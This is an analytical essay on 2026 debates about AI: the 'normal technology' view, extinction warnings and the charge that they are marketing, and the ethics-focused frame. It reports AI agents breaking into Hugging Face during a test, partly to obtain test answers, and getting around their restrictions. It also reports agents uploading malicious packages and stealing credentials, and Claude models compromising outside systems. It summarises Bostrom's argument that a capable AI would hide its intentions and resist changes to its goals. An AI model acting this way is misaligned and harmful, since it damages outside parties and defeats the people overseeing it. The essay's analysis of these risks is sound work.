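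METR estimated that research speed at Anthropic had doubled, which so far fits both views. Some tasks there became far faster while the whole process sped up much less, which is consistent with Amdahl's law. The two views will lead to different predictions if the tasks that still need people start to disappear.

In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with three of the people who wrote AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research. The two sides were surprised to find few strong disagreements about the next few years. According to *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, 2025), both think AI will remain a normal technology until the arrival of "strong AGI", meaning systems that learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best people, and can do virtually everything people do, but faster and more cheaply. Both also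 accept that the normal-technology view will have failed if companies build and deploy such systems within a decade.

Researchers disagree about how strong AGI could be built. AI 2027 predicts that AI will automate its own research and then improve rapidly. Its forecasters' median dates for strong AGI ranged from 2030 to 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor think no lab can produce strong AGI by itself, because building it would require long interaction with the real world, one sector at a time. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

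Some of the shared predictions already look too cautious. The five-author joint statement said AI might match the best humans on most existing benchmarks, including ARC-AGI-3, by 2027 or 2028. GPT-6 Astra came close on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026 with OpenAI's memory features switched on. The statement also predicted that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November puts that prediction in doubt, depending on how much of the work Levent Alpöge did himself. However, neither result shows that ordinary work is changing faster. The statement also says that in 2029 AI might still fail to book a flight to Paris reliably on an ordinary website, and an AI that can prove theorems could still have that weakness.

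Narayanan and Kapoor have since made self-improving AI more central to their work. In 2025 they explained that they hardly discussed it because it wasn't a crux for them. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation called STABL and listed the prospects of self-improvement among the things society needs evidence about. They still expect organisations to determine how quickly AI changes society, and accuse many AI executives of assuming that superintelligence will remove every bottleneck. But they also call for "dramatic institutional change", which suggests that they see some urgency.

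### Dangers that don't wait for adoption

A bank may need years to reorganise itself around AI, but a thief can start using a capable model to break into the bank as soon as he has one. Narayanan and Kapoor concede this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), their reply to Thompson. They therefore base their case about safety on a different argument, that defenders can prepare and can use the same tools as attackers. A reader can agree with them about jobs while rejecting their claims about danger, as Thompson does.

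They call their policy *resilience*, meaning a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Its opposite is *nonproliferation*, which tries to keep powerful AI in few hands, for example by licensing developers or banning models that anyone can download. Fraudulent email shows why they prefer resilience. Nobody can tell from a request for a persuasive message whether it is for a sales campaign or a scam, so a rule inside the model will either block honest users or miss criminals. Spam filters, secure browsers and trained staff work no matter who wrote the message. Similarly, companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences whether or not the customer used AI.

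On this view, restrictions on AI would also only briefly delay the spread of dangerous abilities. Nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but the methods for building AI are widely known, and freely downloadable models are only months behind the best. To keep dangerous abilities out of reach, governments would need ever stricter control over what companies and researchers may publish. If a few companies held all the powerful models, a flaw in one could affect everything that relied on it.

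Narayanan and Kapoor still favour laws that require developers to be open about their systems, report accidents and protect whistleblowers, and they want governments to help people who lose work. They don't think resilience will happen by itself. Schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies have weak defences, and they describe the American government as badly equipped for the patient, coordinated work of strengthening them. They also admit that widely releasing powerful models, as they propose, would make a superintelligence harder to control if they are wrong about the future.

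The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 tests this part of their view. The original essay argued that risks arise mainly when people deploy AI, and that a system would have to behave well in minor roles before anyone trusted it with important ones. But OpenAI's agents attacked an outside company during a test, before any customer had adopted them. The guide also claimed that keeping AI under control "doesn't even seem particularly hard", which is difficult to reconcile with agents that got around their restrictions. On the other hand, OpenAI had missed several warnings, and better containment and monitoring are the kind of ordinary engineering that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. The incident also supports their earlier advice, in the joint statement, to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned.

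### Why personal experience misleads in both directions

Most people judge AI by what it does for them. In *We're living in an AI twilight zone*, a column for Axios, VandeHei and Allen (2026) describe AI as "underwhelming in daily use and terrifying in its trajectory". They contrast a typical mid-career manager with a data scientist at Anthropic. The manager uses AI as a search engine and to polish emails, and finds it pleasant but unremarkable. The data scientist watches it improve all day, spends evenings with other people who do the same, and thinks it could cure cancer or destroy humanity.

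The manager's experience is good evidence of how useful AI is for those emails, but almost no evidence of what the best models can do, because they may be capable of things the manager has never needed or thought to ask for. VandeHei and Allen add that the companies work with unreleased models weeks before the public sees them, so some warnings concern progress that outsiders can't observe.

The data scientist may be worse at predicting how soon AI will change other people's work, despite being better able to judge what it can do. An AI laboratory has skilled users, large budgets and few rules that slow adoption. Someone who works there could easily underestimate how long a hospital will take to approve a tool the laboratory already uses, or how long a court will take to accept it.

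Even people outside the laboratories feel that AI is spreading quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor first dismissed this feeling as a bias, but they now think that people really do get access to AI faster than they did to the internet. In the 1990s, expensive computers and slow connections gave people years to get used to the internet before they relied on it. New AI features now reach everyone at once, so people constantly have to decide whether to use them, often while someone is telling them that they will fall behind. Narayanan and Kapoor add that most people, most of the time, decide not to use the new feature.

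Regular users can also be wrong about their own productivity. In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers who worked on open-source projects they knew well. It randomly allowed or barred the use of AI on each of 246 real tasks. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 per cent, but they actually took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed. Sceptics still quote this result, but the group was small and the tools it used are now far out of date.

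METR reported on a larger experiment in February 2026. Programmers who had taken part in the first trial now took about 18 per cent less time with AI, and new recruits took about 4 per cent less, though the margins of error for both estimates included no gain. METR thinks the true benefit was probably larger, because some programmers had refused to join an experiment in which they might have to work without AI, and others held back the tasks they expected it to help with most.

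## The risk-focused frame and the charge that warnings are marketing

Some of the people who build the most capable AI systems say these systems could kill everyone. In this risk-focused frame, AI is a fast-growing power that people may lose control of or misuse catastrophically. Critics reply that when a company calls its product dangerous, it is advertising the product's power. Both sides became much louder in September 2026, after a young researcher resigned from Anthropic.

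### From the 2023 statement to September 2026

In May 2023, two months after the open letter that called for a pause, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped invent the methods behind today's AI, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In Entman's terms, the signatories named a problem but no cause, and their only remedy was to take the problem seriously. People who disagreed about what to do could therefore sign it, including those who intended to keep building AI.

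The fear that AI could wipe out humanity predates today's AI products. In *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us*, O'Connell (2026) recalls spending months in the mid-2010s with a small group who thought this was likely unless people took very specific precautions. Their leading thinker, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, argued that a machine can become highly capable without sharing its designers' aims, because training may leave it with a goal that nobody intended. A machine can reach almost any goal more easily if it stays switched on, keeps people from altering the goal, and gathers money and computing power. A capable enough system would therefore have reason to do these things, and to hide its intentions until nobody could stop it. In Bostrom's best-known example, a superintelligent machine told to make as many paper clips as possible turns all available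 matter, including people, into paper clips.

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had left Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. He accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure on the people doing it, but didn't call it fake. The next day Evan Hubinger agreed with him, gave his estimate of more than 10 per cent, and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence.

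Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had warned of civilisation-level damage in a 38-page essay in January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) later asked the whole industry to slow down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the break-in at Hugging Face had shown him what a group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within six to twelve months such a group could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that governments then seek a global agreement. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about controlling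 powerful ones.

Coxon and Amodei share the risk-focused frame but disagree about the remedy. According to Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026), Coxon thinks that preventing a global race may take "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He asks instead for a law requiring risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improving AI, and a slower pace overall.

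By then some warnings had become far more urgent. Mother Jones quoted Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, who saw a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or topple a government. The magazine noted that most people who share his worries still expect such dangers in a few years rather than months.

### What "more than 10 per cent" means

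Hubinger's figure is a degree of belief: he considers extinction by AI within a decade more likely than drawing the only red ball from a bag of ten. An insurer can use records of many houses to put the yearly chance of a house fire at one in 300, but Hubinger's figure can't come from counting cases because nobody has records of many civilisations that built a superintelligence.

Such a number usually combines several guesses. Suppose someone puts the chance that a company builds superintelligence within ten years at 50 per cent, the chance that people then lose control of it at 40 per cent, and the chance that this kills everyone at 50 per cent. The product is 10 per cent. Someone whose guesses are 20, 10 and 10 per cent gets 0.2 per cent, which is fifty times lower. These two people would do better to argue about the steps than the total. METR's report on Anthropic is evidence about the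 first step and the July break-in is evidence about the second, but almost nothing observable bears on the third.

Waiting won't settle the argument either, because survival would be only weak evidence that the risk was low, and nobody would be left to learn from extinction. Suppose a reader thinks the chance of extinction this decade is equally likely to be 10 per cent or 0.1 per cent. If humanity survives, her confidence in the higher figure should fall only from 50 to about 47 per cent, because survival was very likely on both views.

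Alex Kantrowitz, who writes the newsletter Big Technology, concludes that the risk is "completely unquantifiable" and rightly adds that a percentage makes guesswork look like mathematics. But a risk can be large even if nobody can measure it, and a government deciding whether to slow AI down has to act on some view of its size. Even a 0.1 per cent chance of eight billion deaths means eight million deaths on average. Such calculations are dangerous, though, because anyone can justify almost any policy by multiplying an invented probability by the largest possible loss. An estimate like Hubinger's is more useful as a reason to ask what he has seen and how he reasons than as an input to a formula.

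The odds of disaster also depend on what people do. In his second essay, Amodei argues that developers can change the odds by how they train and test their systems, so he rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. Anyone who gives an estimate should therefore state what they assume companies and governments will do, which a bare "more than 10 per cent" leaves out. If a warning leads people to prevent a disaster, it can look like a false alarm afterwards.

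### What Vinsel meant by criti-hype

Critics' favourite word for these warnings, criti-hype, comes from the historian of technology Lee Vinsel. In *You're Doing It Wrong*, Vinsel (2021) welcomes the growing amount of writing about technology's problems but objects to criti-hype, which he defines as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". Critics of this kind accept a seller's inflated claims and turn them into warnings, which spreads the claims further. Vinsel argues, for example, that the makers of the documentary *The Social Dilemma* too readily believed what social media companies told advertisers about their ability to steer people's behaviour.

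Vinsel was mostly writing about outsiders, and he thought they were gullible rather than dishonest. In 2026 his term "criti-hype" mainly describes insiders who warn about their own products. Richard Seymour's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026) uses it this way, and so does *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026), which defines it as exaggerated self-criticism that promotes the power of a technology. The newer meaning suggests a motive that Vinsel's definition doesn't require.

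Under either meaning, a warning is criti-hype only if it rests on an exaggerated claim. Someone who calls Hubinger's warning criti-hype has already concluded that AI is less powerful than Hubinger believes, so the label isn't evidence for that conclusion.

### How a warning could sell the product

The marketing charge has several premises, some much stronger than others. The first is that danger implies power. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that customers will adopt AI throughout their lives only if they think it is extraordinarily good, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end the human race. He jokes that if AI can wipe out civilisation, it can surely handle some work emails. Buyers may well reason this way, but they would be reasoning poorly, because a powerful system can still be one they shouldn't trust.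 An agent that breaks into another company during a test is certainly powerful, but an office manager could reasonably decide not to give it access to her email.

The second premise is that power attracts money. Andrew Ng calls talk of extinction "an effective tactic to convince investors", according to NDTV Profit. Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, observes that investors have put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI since the open letter of March 2023. But they might have done so without the warnings, since the companies' revenue was also growing several-fold a year. Jensen Huang's company, Nvidia, has also grown enormously, even though he dismisses the warnings as "made up". Showing that fear raised money would require comparing investors who heard the warnings with similar investors who didn't, or finding investors who said they invested because of the danger. Neither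 Ng nor Serazio offers such evidence.

The third premise is that frightened governments make rules that burden rivals. Ng's example is freely downloadable models. A company that has spent billions on training loses customers when somebody else gives a similar model away, so it gains if regulators restrict free models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants to keep advanced chips out of China and stop unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains a cheap model on the answers of an expensive one. Both measures would protect Anthropic's business. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* recounts that the Chinese newspaper Global Times attacked the plan on these grounds and accused Amodei of seeking "regulatory monopolies".

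Other parts of Amodei's programme fit this premise less well. Embedded evaluators and speed limits would bind Anthropic as well as its rivals. In November he opposed a broad federal ban on state AI laws and any weakening of companies' liability for the harm they cause, although Anthropic would probably gain from both. Rules that apply to everyone may still help Anthropic, because a rich company can afford compliance more easily than a small one. But that is true of nearly all safety regulation, including the rules for aircraft and medicines, and few people would abolish those rules for that reason.

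Seymour adds that "the risk is the justification" for building AI at all, because the companies argue that if it could destroy humanity, conscientious people must build it before reckless people do. Ball (2026), in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, complains more broadly that the industry has set the terms of the debate by persuading the public that its engineers are geniuses. He thinks this is why interviewers ask how likely extinction is but hardly ever ask why these people should count as experts on it. When Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", the presenter replied only, "Wow. Oh my god."

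Ball's criticism of the interviewers is fair, because an expert on training language models isn't necessarily an expert on how civilisations collapse. His larger claim, that the industry imposed the story of extinction, is harder to defend. Ball himself mentions Bostrom's 2014 book, and O'Connell met believers before AI was a large part of everyday life. Seymour recounts that OpenAI's founders used the fear of extinction to justify starting the company in 2015, so the story has long helped to raise money. But the founders adopted it from people who had nothing comparable to sell.

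### Insincerity, sales and truth

People who call the warnings marketing may be claiming that the speakers don't believe what they say, that the warnings help sell AI, or that the warnings are false. Each of these claims can be true without the others. A firm that makes smoke alarms may sincerely warn people about fires, sell more alarms as a result, and be right about fires.

The charge of insincerity is the weakest, and several critics don't make it. Seymour doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger speak in good faith. Ball thinks the industry's leaders now seem to believe their own myth. Serazio calls the warnings part of the sales pitch "intentional or not", and accepts that the risks can be real. Ng comes closer to making the charge when he says companies deliberately stoke fear to get anti-competitive rules.

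Coxon's finances are some evidence that he is sincere. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had given up his Anthropic shares. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* explains that staff must stay six months to receive any and that he left after four. He still owns shares in OpenAI, so he gains if his warning makes the whole industry look valuable and loses if it brings restrictions. Kantrowitz notes that people who denounce AI companies can also expect podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with campaign groups, though he doesn't think this invalidates their warnings.

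In Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over AI safety fears*, Coxon also says that many executives and senior researchers express more fear in private than in the press, where they try to sound sensible. If he is right, the public warnings understate what insiders believe, whereas marketing would exaggerate it. His account relies on his own memory of private conversations, but internal messages could confirm or refute it if a court or a Senate committee obtained them.

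Whether the warnings help sales depends on how customers and investors react, so nobody's private beliefs can settle it. Kantrowitz gives the best reply to this part of the charge when he says that "if it's a marketing attempt, it's a massive failure". The companies have to grow fast to justify their valuations, and the September warnings led politicians to call for hearings and for a halt to building data centres. He thinks such delays would cost the companies far more than the publicity could earn.

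Later events gave Kantrowitz's argument some support. Sam Altman told Fortune that it would be inadvisable for OpenAI to go public in 2026, mainly because of growing concern about safety. Globes' *כך הצליח ציוץ של חוקר בן 27 לדחות הנפקה של טריליון ד'* (2026), an Israeli newspaper report, says analysts had expected the share sale to raise at least $60 billion. But it leaves open whether Coxon caused the delay or only prompted Altman to announce one that OpenAI had already planned. Anthropic continued preparing for its own share sale. Kantrowitz's argument also shows at most that the warnings were bad marketing. Companies do run campaigns that backfire, and a warning that attracts investors can attract legislators months later.

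The third claim, that the warnings are false, depends only on how AI systems behave. Seymour does address this, arguing that a language model is a fixed mathematical function with no inner life, so it has goals only in the sense that a thermostat does. Researchers may find it useful to describe a model's regular behaviour as a goal, but he thinks they are wrong to treat this description as a cause that can produce further goals, such as self-preservation.

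This is a serious objection to careless talk about what machines "want", but a much weaker one to the claim that they are dangerous, because a thermostat heats a room whether or not it wants anything. Bostrom's argument depends only on a system that reliably steers towards some result and finds intermediate steps to it. OpenAI's agents did that in July, when they broke into Hugging Face largely to find the answers to a test. According to Internazionale's *Il panico fa crescere i guadagni* (2026), Seymour replies that the engineers had loosened the restrictions and that the programs did what their designers had equipped them to do. That makes OpenAI responsible, but it doesn't mean the behaviour was intended, since nobody had asked for an attack on an outside company.

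Seymour also says OpenAI inflated its claim to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, because it had built on the work of two mathematicians and nobody had reviewed the result. This example has weakened since he wrote, because even Anders Hansen, who criticised OpenAI's proofs, thinks the computer-checked one solves the problem. The argument that AI's abilities are mostly inflated has become harder to make in mathematics and hacking, where outsiders can check results, but the step from those abilities to human extinction remains speculative.

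### GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview

Sceptics point out that OpenAI has alarmed the public before. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a piece of text in fluent English. It published only a small version and withheld the full one, saying people might use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two Brown University graduates had built and published their own copy.

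The warning attracted a lot of attention, and the feared surge in machine-written deception didn't come that year. OpenAI seems to have overestimated what GPT-2 would do. But the company had warned about misuse by people, not extinction, and had described the slow release as an experiment. A careful developer would also release a model in stages if it didn't know how much damage the model could cause. For most of those nine months, outsiders other than a few research partners couldn't judge whether the full model justified the attention.

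In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected organisations, so they could repair their software before attackers had a similar tool. Critics reacted much as they had in 2019. Katch, in *Capitalist Unrealism*, calls the announcement "doom marketing" and credits Anthropic with a very successful campaign to look like the ethical AI company. But outsiders could judge much more than in 2019, because the central claim was specific. Anthropic said that the model could find large numbers of serious security flaws, and the people who maintain a program can test whether a reported flaw is real. The British government's AI Security Institute also ran its own hacking tests on the model, and METR measured its time horizon.

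Those checks confirmed that Mythos was unusually capable, but not that Anthropic had to hold it back or that the model brought extinction any closer. Anthropic also chose who got access, and some of those organisations were large potential customers, who may want a tool more if it is exclusive. However, it gave up sales to everybody else for a time. The restricted release is therefore consistent with both sincere concern and skilful publicity. The checks do rule out a stronger charge that people could reasonably make in 2019, that the dangerous ability might not exist.

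### Where the two explanations predict different things

Much of the evidence each side quotes fits both explanations, so the comparison is clearer when one writes down in advance what to expect under each.

| What to look at | If the warnings are marketing | If the warnings are sincere |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings shortly before a sale of shares | Likely | Likely, if the danger is growing |
| The company goes on building | Likely | Likely, if staff fear a less careful rival |
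| What insiders say in private | Calmer than in public | At least as worried as in public |
| The rules a company asks for | They mostly burden rivals | They also restrict the company itself |
| Safety and income conflict | Income usually wins | The company often accepts a loss |

Many people find the second row the most suspicious because they don't see why anyone would build something they think might kill everyone. Coxon answered this in his resignation thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* reproduces in Turkish. He thinks many people at OpenAI haven't really absorbed the danger. He says people at Anthropic understand it well but expect nobody else to act responsibly, so they feel obliged to build the technology first.

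That reasoning can be coherent. Suppose a researcher puts the risk of catastrophe at 20 per cent if only careless companies build the technology, and at 15 per cent if her company takes part. Both numbers are horrifying, but she should stay. If her company's presence makes everyone race harder and raises the risk to 25 per cent, she should leave. Hubinger stayed and Coxon left, and this comparison may be almost all they disagreed about. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the newsletter writer Zvi doubts that Anthropic's participation lowers the risk, because a company that leads on safety by staying at the front also pushes its competitors to go faster.

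The last three rows are the useful ones. The only evidence on private opinion is Coxon's testimony, which suggests that the warnings are sincere. On rules, Amodei has asked for some measures that restrict Anthropic and some that protect it. On costs, he says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, but this is the company's own account. Zvi, who is more worried about extinction than most of Anthropic's critics, finds that the company sometimes does the right thing when it hurts the company in the short term and sometimes doesn't. He also thinks its embedded evaluators haven't received the full access Amodei promised, because Anthropic has trade secrets to protect. METR had the same experience when the company removed evidence from its report.

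Anthropic has also published embarrassing facts. Weeks after the July break-in, it disclosed that three versions of Claude had compromised the systems of three organisations because a mistake in its test setup had given the models internet access. Critics can call this disclosure marketing too, since it makes Claude look formidable. But if they count silence as concealment, boasting as hype and confession as criti-hype, no behaviour could contradict their explanation, so it cannot predict what a company will do.

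Another way to test the charge is to set aside warnings from people who sell AI. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, have compared the risk from superintelligent AI to that of nuclear war. Neither Bostrom nor Eliezer Yudkowsky runs an AI company, and Yudkowsky wants companies like Anthropic to stop. Their warnings can't be advertisements for their own AI products. They still have reputations, books and donors to consider, though, and they aren't fully independent of one another. Mother Jones describes the field as a small world, noting that Christiano and Ajeya Cotra of METR, two of its most alarmed voices, are married to each other. Warnings from people who have read the same arguments and socialise together are much weaker evidence than the same number of warnings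 reached independently.

The people who offer reassurance deserve the same scrutiny. A slowdown would reduce Huang's chip sales, and Ng teaches people to use AI. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, has less at stake. She told the BBC only that some of the alarm could be public relations ahead of share sales, a narrower charge that is probably true.

### Taking the harms seriously without the dates

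Some people reject both the predictions of extinction and the idea that the warnings are empty. Gary Marcus argued in September that the harms are real but the dates people give for extinction are not credible. Jones, writing for the British campaign group Pull the Plug, also believes that rogue AI could build biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure. He complains that insiders obscure these risks with round numbers, and that people who keep hearing of imminent catastrophe can no longer tell which warnings to believe.

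This position avoids the weakest part of the risk-focused case, the claim to know that everyone may be dead by a particular year, but it still depends on evidence about speed. Jones wrote in late October that there was no evidence of self-improving AI. A week later, METR published its report on the speed-up at Anthropic. Jones's claim was already too strong, although the speed-up did not involve a system designing its successor without people.

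People on the political left disagree about what to do with the fear that AI will wipe out humanity. Seymour thinks unfounded threats divert opposition and regulation from the damage companies already do, a version of the distraction hypothesis. Jacobin published his article eight days after Garrison Lovely's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), which treats the existential risks as real and the AI industry's concentrated power as the obstacle to managing them. In *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’*, Merchant (2026) is certain that AI won't exterminate the human race, but he thinks the companies behave badly enough that the fear of it may help build a movement against them.

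## The ethics-focused frame and the claim that talk of extinction distracts

Richard Seymour complains that threats of extinction divert opposition from the damage companies already do. This complaint predates the alarm of September 2026. Researchers who study the social effects of AI made it within days of the open letter of March 2023, and their reply to the letter is still a good short statement of the ethics-focused frame.

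### Present harms and the people who bear them

Timnit Gebru and her three co-authors on *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* replied on 31 March through the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru had founded. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks to identify machine-made media. But DAIR (2023) objected that the letter focused on imagined "powerful digital minds" and addressed none of the harms already under way. The reply listed three: companies exploit workers and take other people's data to make profitable products, synthetic media reproduces prejudice and degrades public information, and power is becoming concentrated in a few hands.

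All four of Entman's functions appear here. The problem is the present harm, the cause is companies pursuing profit, and the moral judgement is in words such as "exploitation" and "theft". As a remedy, the researchers want laws requiring companies to label synthetic media, disclose their training data and model designs, and take responsibility for what their systems produce. "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders," they wrote. They also want the people most affected, such as artists, gig workers and immigrants who face automated border controls, to have a say in what companies build.

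Later in 2023, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender gave a longer list of harms in their Scientific American article *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. It includes wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft through management software.

These harms fall unevenly, partly because of how developers build the systems. Margaret Mitchell, another of the four researchers and now chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, explains in The Indian Express' *‘Ethics precedes regulation’* that marginalised people appear less often in training data, so models predict less well for them. A model's average accuracy can hide this gap. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Gebru tested three companies' programs for guessing a person's sex from a photograph. The programs misclassified at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned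 men, but up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women.

The frame's main advantage is that people can believe these harms are real without accepting a forecast. But a list of harms doesn't show how common they are, or whether the software treats people worse than the officials and managers it replaces. A biased program may still be fairer than a biased judge, and finding out requires comparing the two.

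Some of the gravest harms come from AI that works as its users want. The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here*, published after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, cites the journalist Yuval Abraham's 2024 investigation of an Israeli army tool called Lavender. Abraham reported that the army used Lavender to draw up lists of people to kill in Gaza, and used other automated systems to strike them once they were at home with their families. The army has denied using AI to identify militants. If Abraham's account is right, even a complete solution to the alignment problem would not prevent such harm, because the software worked as the army intended.

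### Holding companies responsible when machines misbehave

In September 2026 the science writer Philip Ball applied the frame to the break-in at Hugging Face. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) objects to the word "rogue", as Nguyen and colleagues did, and cites Melanie Mitchell, who points out that OpenAI's engineers had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. The linguist Brigitte Nerlich told him that the outside report on the incident gave the agents job titles such as "coordinators" and "recruiters", but never described the company as the head of a research project with norms to follow.

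Ball is right that such language can shift blame away from OpenAI. But OpenAI can be responsible for an attack that nobody there intended, and Coxon, who fears extinction, also blamed the companies. Readers can therefore accept all of the ethics-focused frame's claims about accountability and still worry about losing control of AI.

The events of 2026 also make it harder to divide the dangers into real and imaginary. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, which takes the opposite side from the magazine's other article, lists further break-ins by agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. In one, according to researchers, OpenAI's agents uploaded about 2,000 malicious packages to RubyGems, a code library many programmers rely on, and tried to steal passwords and other credentials. OpenAI calls its agents' actions there "benign". In 2023 it was reasonable to treat attacks that machines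 launch on outsiders without instructions as hypothetical. By late 2026 such attacks were an immediate harm, although extinction was still hypothetical.

Gebru's position has changed little. In MDZ's *Por qué el discurso apocalíptico de la IA*, an Argentine report, she argues that OpenAI uses mathematical results to impress ordinary people and spread a false story about a superintelligence that doesn't exist. In a CNN interview summarised in Fakti.bg's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue*, she extended this criticism to talk about rivalry between countries. She thinks that if governments treat AI mainly as a matter of national security, they can take decisions about it out of public debate. Bender shares Ball's complaint that journalists rarely question insiders' expertise. Ball reports that Bender also accuses them of ignoring critics or putting them in the "sceptics box".

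### How talk of extinction could push other harms aside

The distraction hypothesis holds only if attention is limited, talk of extinction takes up a lot of it, and that attention would otherwise go to immediate harms rather than to unrelated topics. Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo argued in *Nature* in 2016, six years before ChatGPT was released, that fears about AI's future were drawing attention away from systems already in use.

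Talk of extinction could draw attention away from other harms in two ways. One is crowding out, as when an editor with space for one article about AI runs the one about extinction. The other is contrast, where readers see both stories but the lesser harm looks trivial next to extinction. BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024) describes this effect with the question "Why worry about algorithmic bias when we face a robot apocalypse?" Researchers can look for contrast by questioning individual readers, but to find crowding out they have to count articles, hearings or grants.

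Researchers testing whether talk of extinction distracts from immediate harms also have to decide whether to measure the number of articles on those harms or their share of coverage. Suppose a newspaper publishes 100 articles about AI in one year, 80 of them on immediate harms. The next year a scare about extinction makes AI a bigger subject, and the paper publishes 400 articles, 120 of them on immediate harms. The share has fallen from 80 to 30 per cent, which suggests distraction, but the number has risen by half, which suggests the reverse. A parliamentary committee with ten days for hearings is different, because each day it spends on extinction leaves one fewer for other subjects.

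The claim that talk of extinction distracts is best known from a *Nature* editorial of June 2023, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", which the philosopher Huw Price quotes in his reply, *Big bang, low bar* (2024). The editors dismissed warnings of extinction as "fearmongering narratives" and asked for "serious discussion about actual risks". They also suspected that the warnings were marketing, and thought the picture of an all-powerful machine weakened the arguments for regulation. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in Noema in 2023, also argued that discussing real challenges is more constructive than discussing hypothetical ones. One of its four authors, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, was a vice-president at Google, so people in the industry are on both sides of this argument.

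### Whether a small chance of extinction deserves attention

Price answers with a rule of risk management. The more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Hospitals follow this rule when they examine many people with chest pain who turn out to be healthy, because missing one heart attack is much worse than doing an unnecessary test.

Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. In January 1986 engineers at Thiokol, which supplied its booster rockets, warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals fail. NASA officials objected, Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers, and all seven people aboard died. NASA's managers said they aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, but its engineers put the risk at about one in 100. Price suggests holding AI to the standard of commercial flying, which has roughly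 one serious accident in ten million flights, and calls this a very crude upper bound on the risk people should accept. Anyone who wants to set extinction aside would therefore have to be extremely sure, and he doubts that *Nature*'s editors had the expertise to be that certain.

This rule is a good answer to people who say "stop talking", but it is much less help in deciding how to divide attention. At Price's limit, a one in ten million chance that eight billion people die, the average is 800 deaths. By that arithmetic, the risk deserves about as much attention as an existing harm that will certainly kill 800 people. At a probability of 1 per cent, the average is 80 million deaths, and hardly any existing harm would deserve as much attention. How much extinction deserves therefore depends on its probability, which the two sides disagree about, and on how much good the attention would do.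 Legislators know roughly how to write a law against biased hiring software, but nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe.

Philosophers use the term *Pascal's mugging* for the danger that an imagined disaster could justify almost any policy. Price replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny and that leading scientists such as Stuart Russell take the danger seriously. His reply relies on trusting the right experts, which is what Bender disputes. Price admits that the *Challenger* case was clearer, because the engineers had designed the system they were warning about. The people who warn about superintelligence are predicting the behaviour of something nobody has built.

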